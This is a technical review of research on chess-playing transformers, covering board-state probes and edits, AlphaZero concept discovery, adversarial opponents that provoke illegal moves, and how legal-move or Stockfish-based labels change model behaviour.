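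Training on the legal-move objective removes much of the penalty and improves the agreement throughout the game. This suggests that the low scores of the engine-trained and human-trained models partly reflect style of play.

### Changing the board inside a model

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses its board is to change the board and watch the moves. Karvonen did this with his two human-trained models, which have 8 and 16 layers. He first found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. The probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" form a direction in the space of activations, and he subtracted that direction from the activations in several layers. In general form, the edit is

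$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

where *x* is the model's activations, *p* is the direction from the probe and α sets the size and sign of the change. The written record of the game stayed the same, so the model's input still implied a pawn on c2.

He then drew five moves from the model in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against a board without the pawn. Before the edit, about 41% of the moves were legal on that board, because the models often moved the missing pawn. After the edit, 90.4% of the smaller model's moves and 92.0% of the larger model's were legal.

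The edit seems to do more than make the models less likely to move the pawn. It lowered the share of moves that were legal on the original board from 99.8% to 81.8% for the smaller model and from 99.9% to 85.4% for the larger one. Karvonen explains that the edited models moved other pieces onto the square that the pawn still occupied, for example a queen from d3 to c2. A lower chance of moving the pawn would not by itself explain those moves.

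This result seems to conflict with Balogh and Jelasity's, perhaps because the two studies examined different layers. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in his smaller model. Editing the best layer, in the middle of the network, made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. His probes were also most accurate before the last layer. They classified 99.1% of squares correctly at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and 99.6% at layer 12 of 16 in the larger one.

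The simplest way to reconcile the results is that a model works out the board in its middle layers, uses it there to select moves, and carries what is left of it into the last layer, where it has little effect. If so, the comparison of piece accuracies may reflect only what is left, and an engine-trained model could represent the board very accurately in its middle layers but still get a mediocre score in the last one.

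A second human-trained model responds to edits in a similar way. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on 94 million Lichess games, using the same square-to-square notation as Balogh and Jelasity. Edits through linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, as measured by the probability the model gave to legal moves. Edits through sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into separate concepts, succeeded 41% of the time. Davis and colleagues also report that the model's activations depend on the current position and not on the order of moves that led to it, as they should if they are a real record of the board.

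Their "human" training games include some played by computer programs, since Lichess allows registered bots. Neither paper edits an engine-trained model. For random games, the comparable evidence comes from Othello, where Li and colleagues and later Nanda and colleagues edited the board inside a random-trained model, and its moves then suited the edited board.

### Player skill and other things the games contain

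A world model can include the players' skill as well as the position. Skill helps predict moves in human games because a beginner and an expert will often choose different moves on the same board. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from a model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players had similar ratings, so even crude guesses had small errors, and he switched to the easier task of classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size.

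A random-trained model can't learn to estimate a player's strength, because every player in its data has the same strength. Engine games fall in between, because only Black's strength setting varies. A probe for White's rating would have nothing to distinguish, but a model that could recognise a weak Black would predict Black's moves better.

The skill probes made for Lichess models don't work on models trained on Stockfish games. But a probe is fitted to the activations of one network and usually fails on another, so engine-trained models may still represent player strength. The proper test would be to train a new probe on the engine-trained model to predict Black's strength setting. If it succeeded, the model would resemble a human-trained one in a way that piece accuracy doesn't measure.

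Strong engine play may also contain ideas that human games lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas by passing two sets of positions through AlphaZero's network, one from AlphaZero's own games and one from grandmasters' games. They used 17,184 positions in the analysis and calculated the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions those activations span.

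| | AlphaZero's games | Grandmasters' games |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 728 | 730 |
| Layer 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 |
| Layer 23 | 6,771 | 6,544 |

Positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games are almost equally varied at the input, but AlphaZero's span about 5% more directions at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. But the network learned entirely from AlphaZero's games, so it may represent its own kind of position in more detail. Rank, the number of directions a set spans, also doesn't measure overlap, so two sets of equal rank can have few directions in common.

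They therefore added a test of novelty. They checked whether each direction that seemed to represent a plan in AlphaZero's play could be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The test removed 27.1% of the candidates that had survived an earlier filter. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts. In total, they solved 13 of 52 before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from practice with unusual puzzles.

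The overlap between human and machine knowledge is also large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games. Strong play alone seems enough to teach much of what people know about chess. The Stockfish games in Balogh and Jelasity's study are a less favourable source because one side often plays badly.

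Models trained on engine-annotated positions at first seem different. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that the family of models it belongs to learned from positions annotated by Stockfish. Probes for human ideas such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

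Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers move away from human thinking as the model becomes better at choosing moves. But they did not compare it with a human-trained model, so this shift can't be attributed to engine labels. In Karvonen's human-trained models, the board was also clearest before the last layer, and late layers may generally keep less of the information the final output doesn't need. Lomasov and colleagues' model also receives the full position as input, so it doesn't need to compute where the pieces are.

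### How one could compare the models directly

Two models can have the same piece accuracy but represent the board quite differently, so researchers would have to compare the activations themselves to find out whether an engine-trained model is like a human-trained one. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for models trained on random, engine and human games.

The closest work is Yuan and Søgaard's study of Othello. They passed the same games through two models and looked for a linear mapping that turns one model's activations into the other's. The usual method, called Procrustes alignment, allows only rotations and reflections. If *A* and *B* hold the two models' activations, with one row per position, it finds

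$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert AR - B \rVert$$

The similarity score is the average cosine between the aligned activations. The comparison covered seven pairs of models with different architectures, each trained on 20,000 games. The average score was 82% both when the two models had learned from human games and when they had learned from random ones, so neither source makes the models noticeably more alike. No human-trained model was compared with a random-trained one, which is the comparison that would matter here.

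High similarity scores also need a random baseline. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies Procrustes alignment to board probes for different versions of Othello's rules. For one version, alignment raised the similarity with the standard game from about 0.67 to above 0.90. Random matrices reached about 0.68 after the same treatment, so an aligned score of 0.7 would have been very weak evidence of similarity.

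In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use one architecture both to predict human moves and to learn from an engine's games against itself. Comparing the two kinds of network would show how human and engine games affect a model's judgement, but not how a model works out the position from a list of moves, because these networks receive the board directly.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) have published all 48 of their models and 24 board probes, covering all six datasets, in *chess-models*. To compare the boards inside the random-trained, engine-trained and human-trained models, one could give them the same mixture of games, train new probes at every layer, and align each pair of models. The test would also need a second copy of each model, trained on the same games, to show how similar two models are when they differ only in their random start. According to the paper, training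 one model took between 70 minutes and 37 hours on a single processor, depending on the size of the dataset.

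## How often does an engine-trained model break the rules under attack?

The engine-trained model makes an invalid prediction in 64% of test games against one version of an attack that searches for mistakes, and in 79% against another. Against the same two versions, the human-trained model fails in 48% and 65% of games, and the random-trained model fails in nearly all of them. The models rank differently against weaker opponents. When the opponent moves at random, the engine-trained model fails less often than the random-trained one, but much of that difference is because its games are shorter.

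The figures below are for Balogh and Jelasity's GPT-2 models with the next-token objective and no attached probe, unless stated otherwise.

### Five ways of choosing White's moves

The model plays Black in every test game, and play continues until the model makes an invalid prediction or the game ends under the rules. The five opponents play White and differ only in how they choose among legal moves.

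| Opponent | The legal move it plays |
|---|---|
| Random mover | Any, with equal chances |
| Preferred-move opponent | The one with the highest probability according to the model |
| Least-likely mover | The one with the lowest probability according to the model |
| Board-state oracle | The one after which the board probe has the largest loss |
| Illegal-move oracle | The one after which some illegal reply has the highest probability |

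The preferred-move opponent hardly counts as an attack, because it lets the model play both sides and steps in only when the model would have made an illegal move for White. Vafa and colleagues devised the least-likely mover, which steers the game away from the moves the model predicts. If the model always gives its top answer, every opponent except the random mover plays the same game each time from a given opening, so the study needs 1,000 different warm-up sequences per model.

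The illegal-move oracle is the strongest of the five. If *s* is the game so far and *M*(*r* | *sa*) is the probability the model gives to reply *r* after White's move *a*, the oracle plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{r \notin W(sa)} M(r \mid sa)$$

For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 h7h6, White has 33 legal moves, and the oracle tries each in turn. It adds the move to the game record, runs the model, and scores the move by the highest probability the model gives to any illegal reply. Castling might score 0.002. The bishop check c4f7 leaves Black only two legal replies, the king moves e8f7 and e8e7. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to the illegal knight move g8f6 and 0.30 to e8f7. The check then scores 0.60, more than any other move, so the oracle plays it. The model answers g8f6, and this illegal move ends the test game.

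If the model gave g8f6 a probability of 0.35 and e8f7 a probability of 0.50, the check might still have the highest score, but the model would take the bishop and gain a large material advantage. The oracle's rule ignores material and looks only one reply ahead, so it can't prepare a trap over several moves. A model that finishes a game without breaking the rules may still have weaknesses that an opponent planning further ahead would find.

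The oracle's search is slow. Against the random-trained model, a game with the oracle took 28.7 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.9 seconds with the preferred-move opponent.

The oracle's calculation also doesn't match the way the model plays, because the oracle compares whole moves while the model chooses one token at a time. Suppose that after the check the model gives the starting square g8 a probability of 0.45, split evenly between the illegal moves g8f6 and g8e7, and gives e8f7 0.40. Each knight move has a probability of only 0.225, so e8f7 is the most probable move. But g8 is the most probable first token, so the model starts with g8 and makes an illegal move.

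Balogh and Jelasity also tried a version that adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of taking the largest. This *adaptive oracle* would score the position above at 0.45. It raised the attack success rate from 97.2% to 99.4% for the random-trained model and from about 38.5% to 48.1% for the human-trained one.

### Where the engine-trained model falls

The table gives the share of games in which each model failed, except in the last row, where higher is better. The last column is the random-to-human scale. In the rows marked "sampled", the model drew each token at random from its four most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. The figures in those rows are averages over three runs.

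| Test | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 67.3% | 14.9% | 10.7% | 0.93 |
| Adaptive oracle | 99.4% | 64.4% | 48.1% | 0.68 |
| Illegal-move oracle, sampled | 95.8% | 78.7% | 65.4% | 0.56 |
| Board-state oracle, sampled | 70.6% | 36.6% | 24.0% | 0.73 |
| Preferred-move opponent | 17.2% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 0.16 |
| Model playing both sides | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.7% | 0.32 |
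| Recognising the end of a game | 68.1% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 1.17 |

Against the random mover, the engine-trained model breaks the rules at nearly the same rate as the human-trained one. Against the two illegal-move oracles, its rate is only somewhat more than halfway from the random-trained model's to the human-trained model's. When the model's own choices determine the game, the engine-trained model is closer to the random-trained one, and both do better than the human-trained model. On recognising the end of a game, its result is even further from the random-trained model's than the human-trained model's is.

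When the model plays both sides, nobody corrects White's illegal moves, so the model can fail with either colour. This explains why failure rates are higher than against the preferred-move opponent.

With 1,000 games per test, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points either way, so the gap between 17.2% and 19.0% is too small to show that the random-trained model does better than the engine-trained one against the preferred-move opponent. Results can also vary between training runs, and each model was trained only once. The models with an attached board probe are the closest thing to a second run, since the probe made very little difference to soundness.

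For those models, the position is 0.84 against the random mover and 0.58 against the adaptive oracle. When the models supply the moves, the engine-trained model fails more often than the human-trained one, which reverses their order in the table. With an attached probe, the engine-trained model failed in 26.7% of games against the preferred-move opponent, and the human-trained model failed in 21.1%. When the model played both sides, the rates were 39.5% and 34.9%. The random-trained model had the fewest failures in both tests, as in the table. The positions of 0.16 and 0.32 are therefore unreliable.

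Sampling also affects the failure rate. If a model gives illegal tokens 1% of the probability on each turn, it will draw at least one in 22% of games with 25 replies. Against the preferred-move opponent, sampling raised the human-trained model's failure rate from 28.7% to 62.3%, but the engine-trained model's only from 19.0% to 26.3%. The random-trained model's rate reached 31.5%, so the engine-trained model had the lowest rate of the three with sampling.

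Resignations may explain the human-trained model's jump. Because 70% of Lichess games stop early, a model trained on them may learn to give the end marker some probability in many ordinary positions. This often does no harm when the model always outputs its most likely option, but a model that samples will sooner or later draw the marker. Every Stockfish game was played to its proper end, so the engine-trained model should be less likely to make this mistake.

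Two of the attacks were surprisingly weak against the random-trained model. Without sampling, the board-state oracle beat it in only 54.1% of games and the least-likely mover in 51.6%, both less often than the random mover did, even though the oracle makes the probe's picture of the board much worse. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most low-probability moves are more or less random to the model. An unexpected move isn't necessarily hard to answer legally.

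The engine-trained model withstands the oracles better than the random-trained one despite learning from a third fewer moves, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage. The amount of data could explain part of the gap between the engine-trained and human-trained models, since the Lichess set has 77% more moves than the Stockfish set.

### Winning sooner leaves less time to fail

A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer game. Against the random mover, the random-trained model's games averaged 106.5 moves after the warm-up, counting both players' moves, compared with 51.8 for the engine-trained model and 50.4 for the human-trained model.

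Most of these shorter games probably ended in checkmate, because a random mover does nothing to protect its king. A model that has learned to play well can finish the game sooner than the random-trained model. The engine-trained model does so even though it plays Black, the side that usually lost in its training games.

Dividing the failure rate by the average game length corrects for differences in length. The random-trained model then fails 6.3 times per 1,000 moves, the engine-trained model 2.9 times and the human-trained model 2.1 times. These counts include both players' moves, so the rates per move the model makes are about double. The correction lowers the engine-trained model's position on the scale from 0.93 to 0.82.

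The correction has a larger effect on the size of the gap. If a model's risk of failure is the same on every move, the chance that it fails within *T* moves is

$$F(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

where *h* is the risk per move. For the random-trained model, *h* is 0.0063. If its games had lasted 51.8 moves, as the engine-trained model's did, it would have failed in about 28% of them. That is still almost twice the engine-trained model's 14.9%, but far below 67.3%. On this estimate, game length accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two models.

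Correcting for game length can change how the models rank. Against the preferred-move opponent, the random-trained model has the fewest failures per game but the most per move, with 3.7 per 1,000 moves, compared with 2.6 for the engine-trained model and 3.4 for the human-trained one. Its games are shorter, averaging 46.7 moves, compared with 72.4 for the engine-trained model and 84.8 for the human-trained one.

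Stronger models may also make fewer illegal moves because they attack more and so are in check less often. Most moves are illegal in check, so a strong model might avoid some of the hardest positions without knowing the rules any better. Counting moves doesn't capture this effect, and none of the tests separates it from a better grasp of the rules. A test could do so by giving every model the same positions and asking for one move in each.

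Short games are a less convincing explanation for the results against the illegal-move oracle, because a good opponent can make the random-trained model fail without a long game. The oracle beat that model in 97.2% of their games, which averaged only 51.5 moves, about as long as the engine-trained model's games against the random mover.

### Are the failures illegal moves or false endings?

A failure can be an illegal move or a prediction that the game is over when it isn't. Balogh and Jelasity report a rate for each, but the two rates don't add up to the totals. The gap is very large for the random-trained model against two of the five opponents.

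| Opponent | All failures | Illegal moves | False endings | Unaccounted for | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Least-likely mover | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 96.7 |
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 51.5 |
| Preferred-move opponent | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 46.7 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9 |

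The paper doesn't explain the missing failures, but they are concentrated where games are long. The smaller random sets show the same pattern. As the training set grows from 500,000 to 2 million games, the average length of games against the random mover rises from 79.0 to 92.9 moves, and the share of games unaccounted for rises from 9.4% to 20.0%.

This suggests that the separate rates leave out failures beyond move 150. No training game was longer than that, and in the study's curves many models suddenly become extremely unreliable when a test game passes this point. GPT-2 learns a separate list of numbers for each place in its input, so the lists for places after about the 300th token were never trained. A model may then produce outputs that aren't moves, such as "e8q", and these might belong to neither category. Both explanations are inferences from the figures.

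Which model comes last depends on how many of the missing failures were illegal moves. Against the random mover, the engine-trained model played an illegal move in 12.1% of games, the random-trained model in 9.3% and the human-trained model in 4.9%. These rates put the engine-trained model at −0.64 on the scale, beyond the random end. If all the missing failures were illegal moves, the rates would be 13.8%, 50.9% and 8.3%, and the engine-trained model would be at 0.87.

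In either case, the engine-trained model makes more illegal moves than the human-trained one, because its lowest possible rate (12.1%) is above the human-trained model's highest (8.3%). Whether it makes more or fewer than the random-trained model depends on what the missing failures are.

If they did happen after move 150, there is a good case for leaving them out. They show that a model can't handle games longer than its training games, which is a failure of soundness, but they are weak evidence of how well it learned the rules from those games. Without them, the rates against the random mover are as follows.

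| Per 1,000 moves | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 6.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Illegal moves and false endings, as reported separately | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal moves only, as reported separately | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The engine-trained model's advantage over the random-trained one disappears in the second row. At 2.4 failures per 1,000 moves, the random-trained model would fail in about 12% of 51.8-move games, slightly less than the engine-trained model's 13.2% on the same count. Shorter games and failures past the length limit would then account for almost all of the engine-trained model's lead in the first results table.

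In the third row, the engine-trained model makes illegal moves more than twice as often as either of the others. The models with an attached probe show the same order per game, with 14.7% for the engine-trained model, 10.6% for the random-trained one and 2.9% for the human-trained one. The engine-trained model is therefore probably the worst of the three at finding legal replies to random moves. This conclusion depends on the length explanation, and a breakdown of failures before and after move 150 would settle the question.

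The warm-up openings also complicate the comparison. When a random mover plays on from an opening in a model's own training games, its moves are still like those the random-trained model learned from, but they are unfamiliar to the other two models.

### False endings and missed ones

The random-trained model is by far the best at recognising when a game is over, but it also predicts the most false endings against the random mover. It does so in 16.4% of games, compared with 1.1% for the engine-trained model and 2.4% for the human-trained one. Both can be true because missing an ending lowers a model's score only in the recognition test. In an attack, the game stops as soon as it is over, whether or not the model predicted the ending. The engine-trained model can therefore avoid most false endings against the random mover by rarely predicting the end marker, which would give it a poor recognition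 score.

The pass rate for recognition rises with the number of random games, from 19% with 500,000 games to 33% with 2 million and 68% with 10 million. The model trained on 2 million random games does better than the engine-trained model, which passes 25%, though it had less than a third as many training moves. Random games are clearly better training data for this part of the rules, unless the test games, whose source is unknown, favour models trained on them.

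False endings are more common when the engine-trained and human-trained models play against their own preferred moves. They account for 13.6 of the engine-trained model's 19.0 percentage points of failures, and 21.2 of the human-trained model's 28.7. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the human-trained model learned to copy early resignations. That can't explain the engine-trained model's false endings, because its training games contain no resignations. Those games often end with a successful attack by White, and the model may mistake an ordinary check for checkmate.

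Balogh and Jelasity also write that illegal moves make up the vast majority of successful attacks in almost all cases. Their figures for the largest random-trained model don't fit this well, because false endings outnumber illegal moves against four of the five opponents. One of those four is the illegal-move oracle, which they list as an exception.

### What kinds of illegal move do the models make?

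The study sorts illegal outputs into several types. A model may try to move from an empty square or move one of its opponent's pieces, and only these two errors clearly suggest that it has tracked the board incorrectly. It may pick a piece that can't move that turn, for example because other pieces block it or because it can't stop a check. It may move a piece in a direction that piece never goes, such as a rook along a diagonal, even though the piece has legal moves. Another type covers other illegal moves, including jumping over pieces, castling illegally and moving the king next to the enemy king. The last type is output that isn't a move.

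For every model, the most common mistakes include choosing a piece that can't move and breaking one of the rules in the mixed group. The illegal-move oracle causes more of these rule mistakes than the other opponents. This fits its method, since it can look for a check or a blocked line that makes an otherwise reasonable reply illegal.

Among the more complex mistakes, the engine-trained and human-trained models most often make illegal pawn moves, while random-trained models overwhelmingly make illegal king moves. The paper doesn't give a reason, but the different styles of play may explain it. In good games, the king often stays behind its pawns for much of the game and makes few, fairly predictable moves. In random games, it moves into the open, where the legality of its moves depends more on which squares the enemy attacks. Pawns are difficult because they can move diagonally only to capture,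 so a model that has learned a common recapture may predict it when there is nothing to take.

The engine-trained and human-trained models make a similar mix of mistakes, but this doesn't show that they fail equally often. The mix also depends on the attack, because each game stops at the first mistake the opponent can provoke, and a model may have other weaknesses that are harder to expose.

### The same attacks on LLaMA models

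Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks on models with the LLaMA design, using networks of the same size and the same training games.

| Opponent | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 70.3% | 30.3% | 22.9% | 0.84 |
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.9% | 83.8% | 65.9% | 0.44 |
| Board-state oracle | 52.5% | 26.4% | 9.6% | 0.61 |
| Preferred-move opponent | 28.5% | 17.8% | 28.0% | none |

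The models rank in the same order as before against the random mover and the two oracles. The engine-trained model's failure rate is again closer to the human-trained model's against the random mover than against the illegal-move oracle, where it is slightly closer to the random-trained model's. Against the preferred-move opponent, the random-trained and human-trained models fail almost equally often, so it isn't meaningful to place the engine-trained model between them. The engine-trained model clearly fails least often against that opponent.

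Changing the network changed the failure rates a good deal, even though the training games stayed the same. Against the random mover, the engine-trained model's rate doubled from 14.9% to 30.3%, and the human-trained model's rose from 10.7% to 22.9%. The initial gap of four percentage points between the two models is small compared with these increases.

These results also suggest that the length limit doesn't explain all of the random-trained model's disadvantage. LLaMA encodes token order by rotating vectors through an angle that depends on position, so it doesn't need separately trained numbers for each position. Balogh and Jelasity suspect this is why some LLaMA models can still produce legal moves after move 150. They report that most LLaMA errors happen before that point, and that the random-trained model failed in 70.3% of games against the random mover, more than twice the engine-trained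 model's rate. Some of this gap may still come from stronger models winning sooner.

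## What changes when the positions stay the same and the labels change?

A collection of games supplies both the positions a model is trained on and the labels it learns to predict. Engine games differ from random and human games in both, so the comparisons so far can't show which difference matters. Two studies help to separate them. Balogh and Jelasity kept each set of games but replaced the label, the move played, with all the legal moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from human games and replaced the players' moves with Stockfish's evaluations.

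When the labels are legal moves, models trained on random, engine or human games all fail in about 90% of games against a random mover, mainly because those games run longer than any in training. Human positions labelled with Stockfish's judgements are enough to train a very strong player, but whether it learns to pick legal moves unaided depends on the form of the judgements.

### Four labels for one position

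After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White has 36 legal moves. White played f1b5 in the recorded game, which is reasonable, but an engine would probably choose d4e5, which wins a pawn. The move f1a6 is legal but loses a bishop, and f1g2 is illegal. The table shows the target each kind of label sets for these four moves. The action values are invented but realistic.

| Label | d4e5 | f1b5 | f1a6 | f1g2 (illegal) |
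|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move played | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All legal moves | 1/26 | 1/65 | 1/65 | 0 |
| Engine's best move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action values | 63% | 55% | 32% | none |

The fractions in the second row are unequal because Balogh and Jelasity apply the legal-move objective one token at a time. White has 13 pieces that can move, so each starting square gets 1/13. The pawn on d4 has two possible destinations, so each of its moves gets 1/26. The bishop on f1 has five, so each of its moves gets 1/65. The rook on h1 has only one legal move, which gets the full 1/13, five times as much as each of the bishop's moves.

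For the action values, Ruoss and colleagues convert Stockfish's score *c*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A score of +150 becomes 63%, +50 becomes 55% and −200 becomes 32%.

The labels differ most in how they treat bad moves and illegal ones. If the label is the move played or the best move, f1a6, which is legal but bad, and f1g2, which is illegal, both have a target of zero. The legal-move objective distinguishes the two, but treats f1a6 as no worse than f1b5, a better move. Action values rank all the legal moves and give f1g2 no label.

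### Legal moves as labels

These are the failure rates for the GPT-2 models that Balogh and Jelasity trained with the legal-move objective on the largest dataset of each kind.

| Test | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 87.4% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Preferred-move opponent | 90.0% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Adaptive oracle | 96.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Model playing both sides | 92.1% | 93.6% | 91.6% |

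No row has a gap of more than 4 percentage points, whereas the gap against the random mover was 57 points with the next-token objective. The random-to-human scale is useless here because its two ends are almost equal.

The LLaMA models also fail at similar rates against the random mover, at 83.9%, 91.7% and 88.8%. They differ more against the board-state oracle, which beats the random-trained model in 69.9% of games, the human-trained model in 76.6% and the engine-trained model in 90.4%.

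Failure rates rise even though Balogh and Jelasity argue that this objective teaches the rules better than next-token training does. Against the random mover, the engine-trained model went from failing in about 15% of games to failing in 91%. But its games also became much longer, averaging 129 moves after the warm-up compared with 52 before. The human-trained model's games grew from 50 moves to 132.

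Training a model this way doesn't favor good moves. The model always plays the most probable token, but all 13 starting squares in the example have the same target probability, so tiny training errors decide which piece moves. Against a random mover, neither side favors moves that would finish the game, so it often continues past move 150, the length of the longest training game. According to Balogh and Jelasity, models trained on large datasets with the legal-move objective are especially likely to become unreliable suddenly beyond this point.

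The separate rates for illegal moves and false endings support this explanation. Against the random mover, they add up to 11.8% of games for the random-trained model, 20.1% for the engine-trained one and 16.7% for the human-trained one. That leaves more than 70% of games in each case with a failure of neither recorded kind. Across the three random datasets, the unexplained share rises with the average length of the games:

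| Random training games | Average moves after the warm-up | Failures unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 81 | 12% |
| 2 million | 112 | 41% |
| 10 million | 131 | 76% |

If these failures also come after move 150, the rate of about 90% mostly measures how often games last that long, and the near-tie between the three sources is weak evidence about what each model learned.

LLaMA models fail about as often as GPT-2 models, so GPT-2's learned position embeddings can't be the only cause. But neither design was trained on games longer than 150 moves, so both may have learned patterns that hold only up to that length.

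### Does the legal-move objective teach the rules better?

This objective improves the overlap between a model's likely moves and the legal moves, as expected, since it trains something close to that overlap. A fairer test is whether the model's top-ranked move is legal in ordinary games it hasn't seen. Both objectives are then tested on the same positions, although each model is still tested on its own kind of game.

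| Illegal top moves on unseen games | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token objective | 0.14% | 0.23% | 0.15% |
| Legal-move objective | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

The new labels cut errors by about 60% for the engine-trained model and almost 90% for the human-trained model, but make no real difference for the random-trained model. This makes sense because random games already include every legal move equally often, so a next-token model trained on enough of them will learn the full set of legal moves. Moves like f1a6 are almost absent from Stockfish and human games, so labels that include them add a lot of information.

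Leaving out the unexplained failures, the rates against the random mover also improve. These are illegal moves and false endings per 1,000 moves:

| | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token objective | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Legal-move objective | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The engine-trained model still has the highest rate of the three, so its training positions seem to hurt its performance even when all three models get the same kind of label. It also had the fewest training moves, which may partly explain the higher rate.

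The preferred-move opponent gives a different result. When the labels change from next-token to legal-move, the engine-trained model's illegal-move rate rises from 0.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 moves, and the human-trained model's rises from 0.4 to 2.8. The random-trained model's rate stays at 1.3. In this test the model supplies nearly all the moves for both sides, so its labels also affect which positions it reaches. A next-token model trained on good games makes sensible moves and stays in familiar positions. A legal-move model reaches positions that look more like random play, which only the random-trained model was trained on.

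The new labels also undo the effect of resignations in human games, because they reward the legal continuations instead of the end marker. The human-trained model's pass rate for recognising the end of a game rises from 31% to 61%. The random-trained model's rate barely changes, from 68% to 70%. The engine-trained model's rate only goes from 25% to 27%, because its training games contained no resignations to correct for.

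One likely handicap of the engine games is that their positions offer less choice. If a legal-move model spread its probability evenly over the legal options, its perplexity would equal the typical number of options per token. The measured perplexity is 6.2 for random games, 5.9 for Lichess games and 5.1 for Stockfish games. The Lichess figure is somewhat too high because the model assigns low probability to every resignation. The low Stockfish figure fits the board probes, which suggested that these games have emptier boards, where a player has fewer pieces to move.

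After the labels changed, the engine-trained model made far fewer illegal moves on unseen games, but the probe read the board less accurately from its last layer, with piece accuracy falling from 88.6% to 86.7%. Piece accuracy also fell for the random-trained model, from 88.1% to 84.5%, but rose for the human-trained one, from 91.8% to 92.6%.

### Human positions with Stockfish's answers

Ruoss and colleagues took every position from 10 million Lichess games from February 2023 and removed the duplicates, which left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each position and another 50 on each of its legal moves. This produced 15.3 billion action values, about 29 per position, and would have taken one processor 24 years.

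The models receive each position as a string of 77 characters that lists the contents of the squares, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights. They don't have to work out the board from a list of moves, which was the main task for the models in the earlier comparisons. Their results therefore concern how a model learns to judge a position, and provide little evidence about how it learns to track one.

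This dataset allows three training targets. For a *state value*, the model predicts the chance of winning from a position. For an *action value*, it receives a position and a legal move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. For the *best move*, it predicts the move with the highest action value. Ruoss and colleagues call this last target behavioural cloning, because the model copies an expert's choice.

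To predict a value, the model assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%, each less than one percentage point wide. Its estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities. Training gives some credit to the bins next to the correct one, so an estimate of 62% counts as a smaller mistake than 20% if the label is 63%.

The three kinds of model choose a move *a* in position *s* as follows:

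$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{action value:} \quad & \arg\max_{a} \hat{Q}(s,a) \\
\text{state value:} \quad & \arg\min_{a} \hat{V}(T(s,a)) \\
\text{best move:} \quad & \arg\max_{a} P(a \mid s)
\end{aligned}
$$

In each case, *a* ranges only over the legal moves. $T(s,a)$ is the position after the move, when it is the opponent's turn, so the state-value model selects the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position. In the example above, each value model must run 36 times, once per legal move, while the best-move model runs once.

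The main models learned action values from the full dataset.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Lichess Elo against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | not tested | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | not tested | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 2713 | not tested | 99.8% |

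A puzzle counts as solved only if the model finds the whole sequence of moves. Fewer than 2% of the 10,000 starting positions also occur in the training set, so memorization can't explain the scores.

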